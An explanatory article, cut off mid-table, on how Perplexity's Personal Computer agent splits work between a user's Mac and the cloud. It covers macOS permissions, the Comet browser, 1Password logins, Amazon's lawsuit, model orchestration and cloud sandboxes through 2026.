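# Perplexity Personal Computer: how its agent is divided between the user's Mac and the cloud

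## What Personal Computer is and how it developed in 2026

Personal Computer is software from Perplexity, a San Francisco company best known for its AI search engine, that gives an AI agent standing access to a Mac. Perplexity makes no device of its own, so the user supplies the machine, ideally a Mac mini (Apple's small desktop computer) that stays on around the clock. The software connects the files, apps and logged-in sessions on that machine to Perplexity's servers, where large AI models do most of the reasoning. The user can direct the work from any device, according to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026). The agent is Perplexity Computer, a cloud agent the company had launched a few weeks before it announced Personal Computer. Personal Computer "gives that cloud agent access to the local environment where work happens," Perplexity spokesperson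 Beejoli Shah said in MacTech's *personal computer now available to all users on macos* (2026).

### Basic terms

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. If a user asks for help with a messy downloads folder, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent opens the folder, works out what the files are and moves them. Larger jobs need an orchestrator, which is the model and surrounding software that split a task into steps and assign each step to a model or tool. Goldman (2026) reported in *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* that when Perplexity Computer launched, it used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for orchestration, Google's Gemini for deep research and Google's Veo 3.1 for video. Claude Opus 4.6 was then a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and such models normally run in data centers.

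A local model is smaller and runs on the user's own machine. *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a local model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) went through a folder of tax forms and investment documents and flagged unnecessary fees. Where inference (running a trained model to produce output) happens matters for privacy, because a cloud model can read a tax form only if the form's contents are sent to a server.

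In another demonstration that Nuñez reports, the agent analyzed a file of customer data on the local machine, then posted the analysis to a channel in Slack, the workplace messaging service. It did this through a connector, which is an authorized link to an outside service. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. If an agent writes a faulty script that deletes every file it can find, and runs it in a sandbox, the script can delete only the files inside the sandbox.

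### The two products behind it: Perplexity Computer and Comet

Perplexity launched Perplexity Computer on February 25, 2026. The launch post, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity introduces Perplexity Computer* (2026), presented it as one system for carrying a whole project from research to deployment. The user describes an outcome, and the service breaks it into subtasks for sub-agents, which run on different AI models inside sandboxes on Perplexity's side. Karo (2026) explains this process in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, a review based on nine months of near-daily use. A task can run for hours or, according to the company, months.

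The service drew on 19 models at launch, almost all of them from other companies. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, told Goldman, "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool." Perplexity has a commercial reason to take this position, because it does not build frontier models and has to persuade customers to pay $200 a month for its top plan, Max, when they could go directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Next Web calls persuading them the company's core challenge.

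The older product, Comet, is a web browser that Perplexity released for Windows and macOS on July 9, 2025. At first it was available only to subscribers on Perplexity's most expensive plan, but the company made it a free download that October. Comet uses Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and adds an agent called Comet Assistant, which can summarize a page, send an email or buy a product for the user.

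In February, Perplexity Computer could use connectors to reach accounts such as Gmail, but it had no persistent access to files on the user's computer. Personal Computer added that access. According to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer*, it lets both Perplexity Computer and Comet Assistant act on the user's machine. MacTech lists control of the Comet browser among its abilities, along with access to local files and native Mac apps. Comet is therefore both a tool the agent operates and a product with its own agent.

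### OpenClaw and the change of March 2026

People were already running agents on Mac minis by then. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, often ran on a separate Mac mini, with deep access to the machine's files and settings. Goldman called Perplexity Computer "an OpenClaw for everyone else", but Srinivas distinguished the two. He compared OpenClaw's approach to malware, because an agent with broad access to files, passwords and settings can easily damage or expose data. Perplexity's agent worked remotely in a locked-down environment and did not control anyone's personal device. Srinivas also claimed that it was more convenient, because OpenClaw had taken Perplexity's own engineers a long time to set up.

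On March 11, two weeks after the February launch, Perplexity announced an agent for the Mac mini. The company described it as "an always on, local merge with Perplexity Computer" that would work across the user's files, apps and sessions (quoted in Hall, *Perplexity's Personal Computer is a cloud-based AI agent running on Mac mini*).

The February argument had treated where the agent's program runs and what the agent can reach as the same issue. Personal Computer kept the planning and most of the model work on Perplexity's servers, so the contrast with OpenClaw still held for where the program runs, but no longer for what it can reach. The dangers Srinivas had named come mostly from access, and an agent in a data center with permission to change files on a Mac can ruin them as thoroughly as one running on the Mac. Perplexity now offered control instead of isolation. The Next Web reported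 that the user must approve sensitive actions, each session leaves an audit trail, and a kill switch stops the agent. The change did not affect the claim of easier setup.

### From waitlist to local-first mode

Perplexity made the March 11 announcement at Ask 2026, its first developer conference, where Srinivas also said that "an AI operating system takes objectives". Nobody outside the company could use the product yet. Perplexity opened a waitlist and restricted access to Max subscribers, whose $200 monthly fee included 10,000 credits, the units Perplexity uses to measure usage. Two days later, according to the timeline in Karo's review, it opened the cloud service, Perplexity Computer, to subscribers on its cheaper Pro plan, while Personal Computer still had a waitlist.

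Perplexity released the software on April 16. Its post, quoted by MacDailyNews (2026), offered it to "all Perplexity Max subscribers and everyone on the waitlist". MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* describes a slightly narrower rollout, to Max subscribers with waitlist members first, that excluded the $20-a-month Pro plan. The software ran on any Mac with macOS 14 Sonoma or later. Perplexity recommended a Mac mini that stays awake, so that the agent could work at any hour. Users could start and manage tasks from an iPhone.

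On May 7 Perplexity released a new Mac app and extended Personal Computer to Pro and Enterprise subscribers. Anyone could download the app and use it for everyday queries, attachments and dictation, but the agent features still required a Pro or Max subscription, as Sweezy explains in *Perplexity's Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users*. That headline and Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users* are accurate only for the app. Perplexity said it would retire its older Mac app within weeks.

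Up to this point the Mac supplied files and apps, and the cloud supplied nearly all the inference. On June 2 Perplexity announced "hybrid inference", which would divide the model work between the user's device and the cloud. The motives included privacy and cost, since Perplexity doesn't have to pay for a server to run steps that run on the customer's hardware. LeoDex's *Perplexity Hybrid Inference Splits AI Work Between Device and Cloud* put the rollout in July. LeoDex is a minor outlet and weak evidence for the date, but if the date is right, the Mac version came at least a month late.

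Meanwhile, on August 25, Perplexity launched Portable Computer, a separate product that runs the whole agent on the user's own hardware and asks permission before sending any step to a cloud model. Nuñez reported that it ran on Linux rather than macOS, on either Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop machine or a computer with an Nvidia RTX graphics card that has at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and that Perplexity promised a Windows version for September. Pro, Max and both Enterprise plans included it.

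The June plan reached the Mac on September 1 under a new name, hybrid compute. Each task starts in the cloud, and steps that involve private information can run on a local model. Until then, the AI processing behind Personal Computer had been "primarily cloud-based", according to *Perplexity Introduces 'Hybrid Compute' for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* (Voorhees, 2026). The feature needs a Mac with Apple silicon, the Apple-designed processors that have replaced Intel's since 2020.

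Local-first mode, which followed on October 20, starts a task on the Mac instead of in the cloud. Both the model and the agent directing it run on the Mac, and data goes to the cloud only with the user's approval. Hall (2026) reported in *Perplexity's Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* that the mode works without an internet connection. Perplexity made it available to Pro, Max and Enterprise subscribers and recommended an Apple silicon Mac with at least 36 gigabytes of memory, according to Voorhees (2026) in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*. The original software had much lower requirements. This mode was also the closest Perplexity came to the arrangement Srinivas had criticized in February, an agent that runs on the user's machine, although Perplexity's version runs its code and tools in a sandbox.

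In November 2026, Perplexity's changes were to the cloud service. On November 5 it introduced Teammates, agents that hold a continuing role, such as monitoring bug reports or tracking metrics, and return finished work for review. *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* (Sugue, 2026) describes a research preview on the web for individual Max subscribers, but not Pro users. *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that each Teammate has its own desktop and browser, and that Perplexity plans mobile and desktop versions. On November 9 the company added a weekly allowance of Computer use to paid Pro plans, which Karo lists as the latest change. As of early December, local-first mode remains the newest way to run the agent on a Mac.

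### What the names mean

Perplexity Computer, Personal Computer and Portable Computer are products. Hybrid compute and local-first mode are ways of running the agent through the Mac app. They differ in where a task starts and which models it may use.

| Name | What it is | Where a task starts | Where the models run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Computer | Cloud agent service | Cloud | Cloud |
| Personal Computer | Extension of that service to the files, apps and browser on a Mac | Cloud, unless the user picks local-first mode | Mostly cloud, unless the user picks a local option |
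| Portable Computer | Separate version of the agent for Nvidia hardware | User's machine | User's machine; cloud with permission |
| Hybrid compute | Mode on Apple silicon Macs | Cloud | Cloud, with a local model for private steps |
| Local-first mode | Mode on Apple silicon Macs | Mac | Mac; cloud with permission |

Press reports often miss these distinctions. Personal Computer depends on the cloud service, Perplexity Computer, and both continue to exist, but ForkLog treated Perplexity Computer as the "initial version" of a product and the March announcement as its update. Perplexity's own wording causes some of the confusion. Its October post announced that "Perplexity Computer" could now run fully on a Mac, which uses the cloud service's name for software that can work without the cloud. Writers have since coined their own names for the October mode. Voorhees calls it "Local Computer",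 while Karo calls it "Local Mode" and counts it as separate from Personal Computer.

The meaning of "hybrid" also changed during the year. In April, the company described Personal Computer as "elegantly hybridizing the local and server environments", as quoted in Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac*. It meant that cloud models worked on local files. Since September, "hybrid compute" has meant that the Mac also does some of the inference. The phrase "running on a Mac" can also mislead in anything written before September. The title of Hall's March article describes a "cloud-based AI agent running on Mac mini", but that agent used the Mac mini for local access and did nearly all of its reasoning in the cloud.

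## What the software on the Mac can reach

Through Perplexity's Mac app, the agent can read and write files, operate native apps (programs installed on the Mac, such as Mail), control the Comet browser, and use websites where the user is already logged in. Except in the later local modes, the cloud does the heavy computing and the app handles only file access and app control. Cult of Mac points out that users therefore don't need a top-end machine.

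Perplexity has published little about how the app works internally. Press reports and court documents cover some of it, and how macOS and web browsers generally work explains much of the rest.

### Files and native apps

AppleInsider reports that the agent can search folders and rename or modify files. If a user asks it to sort a downloads folder, it may be able to place "invoice-march.pdf" by name, but it has to open "scan0012.pdf" to learn what the file is. If the agent mistakes a tax form for a receipt and files it as one, the user may not notice until the form is due.

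Perplexity says the agent creates files in a secure sandbox, according to MacRumors. The sandbox offers less protection to existing documents, since renaming or editing one in place changes the original.

To use the agent with native apps, the user presses both Command keys and types or speaks a request. MacRumors reports that the agent can see active apps and work across any Mac app, and AppleInsider names Mail, Calendar and Messages as examples. According to heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable*, the app asks for accessibility permission during setup and uses it to control the Mac. Apple built its accessibility functions for screen readers and other aids for people with disabilities. They let one program read the text and labels in another program's windows, press its buttons and type into its fields. An agent with this permission can change almost anything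 in an app that the user could change by hand.

This kind of control breaks easily. Some programs draw their own buttons without the labels that accessibility software depends on, and an update can move a menu item. A dialog box that opens at the wrong moment can receive text meant for another window. These are general weaknesses of the method, and a capable model can recover from some of the resulting errors by looking at the screen again.

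### What macOS enforces and what Perplexity promises

macOS has its own controls on what an app may touch, which apply to Perplexity's app as they do to any other. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, part of the company's security guide, lists four permissions that matter here.

| Permission | What it allows | Example of use by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files and folders | Access to Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive, and network and removable drives | Sorting a downloads folder |
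| Full disk access | Access to the whole storage device, including data kept by apps such as Mail and Messages | Searching everything on the Mac |
| Accessibility | Reading and operating the windows of other apps | Filling in a form in an accounting program |
| Automation | Sending commands, known as Apple events, directly to other apps | Telling Mail to draft a message |

An app can ask for access to particular folders when it needs them, but for full disk access the user has to add the app in System Settings. Accessibility permission allows much more than its name suggests. Apple requires permission for accessibility and automation partly so that apps can't use them to get around the other protections. Without that rule, an app barred from the Documents folder could open a document in a text editor and read it from the editor's window.

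Heise reports that Personal Computer requests the accessibility permission. Only Times of AI, a weak source, lists full disk access as a setup step. Users can check which permissions it has requested, and withdraw any of them, under Privacy & Security in System Settings.

If the user refuses access to a folder, macOS blocks the app from reading it directly, even if the agent misbehaves. But the permission applies to the app, not to a particular task. If a user gives the agent access to the Documents folder to find one contract, every later task has that access too, including those that run overnight. The permissions also don't control what the app sends to a server after it has read a file.

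Perplexity's own software has to provide any finer controls than that, including the audit trail and the kill switch. It also has to fulfil the company's promise, reported by MacRumors, that the agent's actions are visible and reversible. AppleInsider adds that sensitive actions need two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code. macOS does not guarantee any of this, and heise said at launch that tests would have to show how the auditing and undoing worked in practice. Software can restore an old file name if it kept a record of it, but it can't reverse every action, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

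Perplexity distributes the app from its own website rather than Apple's App Store, as iClarified (2026) noted in May. Apple requires Mac App Store apps to run in a system sandbox that restricts them by default, but apps from elsewhere don't have to. The restrictions on Personal Computer therefore depend more on the user's choices in System Settings and on Perplexity's engineering.

### Why the Mac stays on

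The agent can use the Mac's files, apps and browser only while the Mac is awake. If a laptop sleeps when its owner closes the lid, the cloud service may be able to continue with web research, but any step that needs a local file has to wait. A Mac mini that never sleeps avoids the problem. iClarified's *Perplexity Highlights 24/7 Mac Mini Use While Expanding 'Computer' Platform* (2026) describes the intended use, in which the user starts a multi-step job from another device and comes back to find it finished on the desktop.

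The phone then works as a remote control. iClarified's *Perplexity Launches 'Personal Computer' for Mac to Automate Desktop Workflows* (2026) reports that Perplexity also promotes the phone's access to files that exist only on the user's Mac at home. AppleInsider reports that a task begun on an iPhone can continue on the Mac.

When a cloud model directs the work, the Mac stops receiving instructions if it loses its internet connection, although the local-first mode of October 2026 can continue with work that doesn't need the web. A restart can also stop the work. According to Apple's guide, a Mac with FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, requires valid credentials before it finishes starting up. After a power cut, a Mac mini in an empty house may stay out of the agent's reach until someone enters a password, even if electricity and internet have returned.

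macOS 14 is the better-supported minimum for the spring versions. It was the requirement in April and, according to Cult of Mac, still applied when Perplexity widened access in May. WhatsChat's *Unlocking Mac AI* puts the minimum at macOS 15 Sequoia, but it is unreliable, since it wrongly lists a free account as sufficient.

When Apple (2026) announced new versions of the Mac mini on August 25, it called the computer "the leading desktop for always-on agentic computing" but did not mention Perplexity. The M6 version starts at $899 and the faster M5 Pro version at $1,699, and both reached customers from September 22. Apple's main claim for the M6 version is that its AI performance is up to four times that of its M4 predecessor. That hardly matters if the AI models run in the cloud, so the M6 version should be enough for Personal Computer as Perplexity first released it. But it has at most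 32 gigabytes of memory, less than the 36 recommended for local-first mode, while buyers can order the M5 Pro version with up to 64.

### Comet, connectors and logged-in sessions

The best description of how Comet Assistant works comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the appeal ruling by the law firm Ropes & Gray, when a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyze the images and return navigation instructions. The user's browser then carries out the steps and communicates with Amazon directly.

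Personal Computer probably works similarly when it controls Comet, though the court considered only the browser's own Assistant. The agent receives a picture of the page, including any address, order history or bank balance shown on it. It can change whatever the page lets the user change. It can fail by misreading the picture, or get stuck when a login expires or a website blocks it.

Comet gives Personal Computer access to web tools that Perplexity has no connector for. Where a connector exists, the agent and the service exchange structured data. For example, Perplexity has connectors for Snowflake and Databricks, which companies use to store and analyze data. If an analyst asks for last quarter's sales, the agent can send a query through the connector and get the figures back as numbers. If it worked through the screen instead, it would have to open a dashboard, find the right chart and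 read the values from an image.

A connector also gives the other company more control. That company can usually see that Perplexity's software is making the request, limit the software to certain functions (such as reading messages but not sending them) and cut it off without locking out the user. An agent that works through the screen can do anything the user can do on the site. The advantage of this approach is that the agent can use almost any website without Perplexity having to reach an agreement with each one.

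The agent can act in the user's accounts because it uses the browser's logged-in sessions. When someone logs in to a website, the site normally gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any request with a valid cookie as coming from the account holder, so an agent in that browser doesn't need to enter the password or repeat any two-factor check. The site may still ask for a password or code before a sensitive step such as changing the account's email address, but it often allows ordinary purchases and messages without one.

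A browser identifies itself to websites through a line of text called a user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it. The agent's purchases were meant to look to Amazon like the customer's own.

### How 1Password hides credentials from the model

If the user isn't logged in, the agent has to get through the login page without learning the password. Perplexity works with the password manager 1Password to do this. In Comet, the 1Password browser extension fills in the login, so the password does not enter the model's context (the text and images the model works from). 1Password says the user has to trigger this step explicitly. When some customers worried about what the partnership might expose, 1Password staff replied on the company's forum that neither Perplexity nor Comet can see into a customer's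 vault of saved passwords.

The arrangement for Perplexity Computer is more ambitious. Torrey (2026), in *1Password and Perplexity expand partnership to secure access for Perplexity Computer*, gives the example of a 12-person accounting firm whose agent requests each client's login from 1Password, collects tax documents from banks and files extensions with the tax authorities. Torrey describes this in the present tense but also says the two companies are "working toward" a model in which the agent gets access as each task requires it, so at least part of the arrangement was a plan as of April 30.

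1Password's product for Anthropic's Claude is one example of such a handover. Claude requests a login, and the user approves it, chooses another or refuses. According to 1Password, it then fills in the details through a separate channel while Claude stops reading the page. The pause matters for any agent that works from screenshots, because login pages often show one-time codes in plain text.

Hiding the password from the agent keeps it out of Perplexity's records and prevents anyone from tricking the model into revealing it. It does not limit what the agent can do after login. For example, an agent logged in to a bank account can still make a payment unless the bank or Perplexity's software stops it.

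### Amazon's lawsuit

Amazon has objected to Comet's use of customer accounts since 2025. It put up a technical barrier on August 19 of that year, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours, according to the complaint as summarized in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On October 31, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing the company of refusing to operate transparently and of entering Amazon's store covertly. Amazon sued four days later, alleging that Perplexity committed computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

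The main claim relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorization. On March 9, 2026, two days before Perplexity announced Personal Computer, a district judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put that order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

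The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon when the agent shops. Stockopedia reported that at the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a possible analogy in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes into Amazon's computers. That view would have favored Amazon, but the court rejected it on August 4 and threw out the injunction. It read "access" as entering a computer system and held that the user had done this with the Assistant's help, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court decided this because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never contacted it directly.

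The court expressly limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA, for this Assistant on this website and on the evidence before it. It did not say whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does, according to the passage quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon also remains free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. Ropes & Gray gives the data company hiQ's case against LinkedIn as a precedent. hiQ won an appeal under the CFAA, but the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

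MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10 after Amazon asked it to reconsider. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If the disputed statement is about which machines contact Amazon, the accusation concerns the fact on which the August ruling rests. The amended complaint is the latest reported step. The dispute remains open, and the March injunction is no longer in force.

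The contract argument could also affect users. Amazon began blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, on September 20, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". By that reasoning, a customer who sends such an agent may be in breach. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon suspended some customers' accounts in the Comet dispute before reversing course, and that the law generally holds people responsible for what their agents do.

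Under the ruling, it may matter legally whether Personal Computer's agent browses from the Mac or the cloud. When the agent drives Comet on the user's Mac, the user's browser contacts the website, as in the arrangement the court considered. A browser running in Perplexity's cloud would contact the website from Perplexity's servers, and Ropes & Gray warns that such designs might lead to a different result. The firm also says the analysis may change as agents act with less direction from the user. Having the agent shop overnight on a Mac mini under a standing instruction is further from the facts of the Amazon case than asking Comet to find a product and watching it search.

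## How the cloud service plans a task and assigns models

Perplexity has described in outline how its cloud service plans a task, and outside analysts have filled in some of the details.

### From a goal to a finished task

The orchestrator starts by splitting the user's goal into steps for sub-agents. Perplexity's help page *What is Computer?* gives the example of a user who wants research on five competitors, a comparison of their prices, a slide deck and an email to the team. The five searches can run at the same time because none depends on the others. But the slides depend on the comparison, and the email depends on the slides, so the orchestrator also has to put the steps in the right order.

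Since May 2026, the service has shown the user a plan before it starts a long or expensive task. According to Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's changelog, the user can approve the plan, adjust its scope or ask for a revision before any sub-agent begins. Sub-agents can create their own sub-agents, according to Adversa AI's *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, so the plan may not list everything that follows.

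Each sub-agent gets one part of the job, a model to run on and a set of tools. The tools include web search, code, connectors and, with Personal Computer, the files and apps on the Mac. For research, Perplexity uses a method it calls Search as Code, in which the model writes a short program that runs many searches, then filters, ranks and deduplicates the results. Usually, a model instead runs one search and reads the results before choosing the next, which is slow when a task needs dozens of searches. Perplexity reported in August that two rounds of changes had raised the method's "execution reliability" from 81.9% to 92.6%. If that is the share of runs that finish without an error, about one in 14 still failed.

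*Perplexity Computer*, an outside reconstruction of the system, describes sub-agents coordinating through a shared filesystem. For example, one sub-agent can save a table of prices as a file, and another can open it to make a chart.

When the service runs into a problem, it revises the plan and, Techzine reports, creates new sub-agents. For example, if a competitor's website blocks the search, a new sub-agent might look for the same prices in an online catalog. Since April, the user has also been able to stop a single sub-agent or type a new instruction while it works. The task ends when the orchestrator judges the result complete. If that judgment is wrong, the user gets an incomplete result that looks finished.

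### Which models do which jobs

The February launch post, reproduced by The Tech Outlook, lists jobs for six models or model families. Claude Opus 4.6, the orchestrator, also handled coding, according to VentureBeat. Perplexity has since changed several of the defaults. A dash in the table means the launch post or the later release notes list no default for that job.

| Job | At launch, February 2026 | Later default |
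|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 (April), then GPT-5.5 (May); can vary with the effort level since September |
| Deep research | Gemini | – |
| Images | Nano Banana, from Google | GPT Image 2 (May) |
| Video | Veo 3.1 | – |
| Quick, simple steps | Grok | – |
| Wide searches and finding details in long texts | ChatGPT 5.2 | – |
| Sub-agents in general | – | GPT-5.6 Terra (August) |
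| Scheduled automations | – | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |

At launch, Perplexity said that Opus matched each task to the model best suited to it. But the general default for sub-agents introduced in August suggests that much of the work now goes to one model unless the orchestrator or the user picks another.

Perplexity no longer relies on a single model as the orchestrator. In July, it added Claude Fable 5 as an option and let users change orchestrators between turns of the same task, so they could plan with an expensive model and make small corrections with a cheap one. In September, it introduced Effort Mode, first on the web for personal accounts. The user picks Light, Standard, High or Ultra, and Perplexity chooses the model and how much reasoning it does. GPT-6.1 Sol has powered Light since October, but the release notes don't list the models behind the other three levels. Users can still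 select a particular model, such as GPT-6 Astra, if their plan allows it.

Reports give the number of models as 19, 20 or "more than 20", mainly because the list changed and Perplexity counted loosely. The February launch post said 19. The Next Web reported 20 at the March conference, while Perplexity's release notes from the same week used both "20" and "20+". By May, in the statement MacTech published, Perplexity's spokesperson said even the February launch had "more than 20 foundation models."

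All these numbers count the models available, including ones that only make images or video. They don't show how many work on a given task, and a price comparison may need only two or three. Model Council, a feature Perplexity had added by August, instead gives the same question to two to eight models and reports where their answers agree and disagree.

### A price comparison, step by step

Suppose the owner of a garden shop is at a trade fair and asks from her phone, "Compare our prices with the three other garden shops in town." Her price list is a spreadsheet on her office Mac, which is awake, and she has given Perplexity's app access to the folder it's in. The table follows this example through the original design, as it worked between April and August 2026. Perplexity hasn't published the messages that pass between the Mac and its servers, so the data flows are inferences from its general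 description.

| Step | Where it runs | What crosses the network | What Perplexity's servers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The owner makes the request | Phone | The text of the request | The request |
| 2. The orchestrator plans the task | Cloud | Any question or plan for her to approve, and her reply | The request and her reply |
| 3. Sub-agents look up the other shops' prices | Cloud | Web searches and public pages | The shops' names, products and public prices |
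| 4. The app finds and opens the price list | Mac, on instructions from the cloud | Instructions to the Mac; file names and the list's contents to the cloud | The file names and the contents of the list |
| 5. Models and code compare the prices | Cloud | Nothing more from the Mac | Both sets of prices and the differences |
| 6. The orchestrator fills a gap | Cloud | Another search and another public page | The missing detail |
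| 7. The service delivers the result | Cloud, Mac and phone | A spreadsheet to the Mac and a summary to the phone | The finished comparison |

The plan changes at step 6. If one shop sells fertilizer in 2-kilogram bags and another in 5-kilogram bags, the comparison has to use the price per kilogram. If a shop's page gives no weight, the orchestrator can send a sub-agent to find it on the manufacturer's website.

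Step 4 matters most for privacy. If the spreadsheet also lists what the owner pays her suppliers, the app may send that too, and Perplexity's servers then hold her profit margins as well as her prices. The text may also reach the company that runs the model reading it, such as Anthropic or Google. Perplexity didn't add a check on the Mac for personal information in outgoing text until it introduced hybrid compute, and a supplier's price isn't usually considered personal information.

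Before hybrid compute arrived in September, Personal Computer processed intensive tasks on Perplexity's servers, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026). Some April coverage wrongly said that the Mac itself analyzed private data. When Perplexity released the Mac app, for example, gentic.news inferred from the company's promise of security that it was "likely leveraging on-device processing".

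### The cloud sandbox

The code that compares the prices in step 5 runs in a sandbox in Perplexity's cloud. VentureBeat reported in March that each session had its own Firecracker virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Amazon Web Services developed Firecracker to create small virtual machines very quickly. Containers, the common alternative, also start fast, but they share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program in one container reach another. With a separate virtual machine for each session, faulty code in the shop owner's task should not be able to access another customer's files.

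NeuronFeed, an aggregator, described Perplexity's sandbox service for developers slightly differently, saying that each session runs in an isolated Kubernetes pod. Kubernetes manages large numbers of containers, and a pod is a small group of them. The two descriptions are compatible because a pod can run inside a virtual machine.

On July 15 Perplexity announced a new sandbox, SPACE (Sandboxed Platform for Agentic Code Execution). The company said that SPACE runs every Computer session, according to Karo's *What Is Perplexity SPACE?* (2026). SPACE still uses Firecracker but can also pause a session, resume it or split it into several copies, SiliconANGLE reports in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026). It saves the machine's memory and files as often as once a minute and can keep them for up to a week. In the week before the announcement, Perplexity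 counted 1.25 million new sandboxes and 11.9 million reconnections to existing ones.

Saved sessions let a long task resume after an interruption, but they keep data on the server for longer. If the owner's price list was in the sandbox when SPACE saved the session, a copy could remain on the server for days after the comparison was done. SiliconANGLE reports that customers can supply their own encryption keys, and that new sandboxes can't read the stored data once a customer revokes the key. Passwords and access keys stay outside the sandbox.

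Outside analysts support part of this account. Adversa AI cites an independent researcher who reverse-engineered the system and found no credentials inside the sandbox. The researcher identified three parts: Perplexity's backend, a Linux sandbox from E2B, and a separate cloud browser. These findings may describe the system before SPACE, since Perplexity says it tested ready-made sandboxes before designing its own. Adversa gives the sandbox's isolation its highest rating, though it relies partly on Perplexity's own documents. It also gives the product's overall risk score as 6.2 in one place and 4.00 in another, so its findings are more useful than its scores.

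Isolation protects customers from one another and protects Perplexity's own systems from bad code. It does not hide the price list from Perplexity.

### Perplexity's evidence for using many models

Perplexity's main evidence that a mix of models works better than any single model is its own usage data. In January 2025, two models handled 90% of its enterprise customers' queries, but by December no model handled more than 25%, according to figures in The Next Web and VentureBeat. VentureBeat says the data supports Perplexity's bet that businesses will want to send each task to the best available model.

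The figures show that usage spread across models, but they don't measure whether the answers got better. Usage could have spread because Perplexity offered more models, changed its defaults or sent queries to cheaper ones. It would also spread if several models had become about equally good, which would make choosing among them matter less. The data also ends two months before Perplexity Computer existed, so it can't show how well the orchestrator assigns work. A proper test would give the same tasks and tools to the mixed system and to the best single model, then have judges grade the results without knowing which system produced them.

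The evidence that the choice of model affects cost is stronger. Perplexity reported in August that Grok 4.6 matched Claude Fable 5's score on the WANDR benchmark at $7.58 per task instead of $20.30. If that holds for customers' real work, a service can save a lot of money by using the cheaper model when it is good enough. However, the comparison is between two single models and doesn't test a combination.

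Perplexity also studied more than 16,000 queries from its own teams. It compared the work with benchmarks used by organizations such as McKinsey, Harvard, MIT and Boston Consulting Group, and estimated that Computer had done 3.25 years of work in four weeks and saved about $1.6 million in labor costs, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks*.

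That works out to about $100 saved per query. The implied labor time and hourly rate depend on how a year is defined. If a year is 2,000 working hours, the average query replaced about 24 minutes of labor at $246 an hour, which is closer to a consultant's fee than to an ordinary office wage. If it is a calendar year of 8,760 hours, the query replaced nearly two hours at $56 an hour.

The study has larger problems than this. Benchmarks can estimate how long a person would need to write a report, but not whether anyone would have written it without the AI. The published totals don't show how much time employees spent checking and correcting the output. Perplexity evaluated its own product on its own staff, who may be unusually good at using it. Because the study compares the product with human labor, even an accurate result would not show that 20 models do better than one.

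Researchers at Perplexity and Harvard later ran a study with a stronger design. They matched nearly identical opening queries that the same people had sent to Perplexity's search product and to Computer, and found that Computer did better. But three of the four authors work for Perplexity, the data is Perplexity's own, and the study includes no competitor's product, as PPC Land notes.

### When splitting up the work helps

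The best independent evidence on orchestration comes from *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oracle, the University of Southern California and the University of Pennsylvania. They tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required evidence from files, databases, documents and the web. They compared a single agent that did everything with a system in which a planner split the question into parts, specialist agents worked on them separately, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back.

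The effect depended on how a model behaved when it worked alone. Some models investigated carefully, some often answered without looking at the data, and some looked but gave up too early.

| Behavior when working alone | Models | Change in accuracy with orchestration | Cost compared with working alone |
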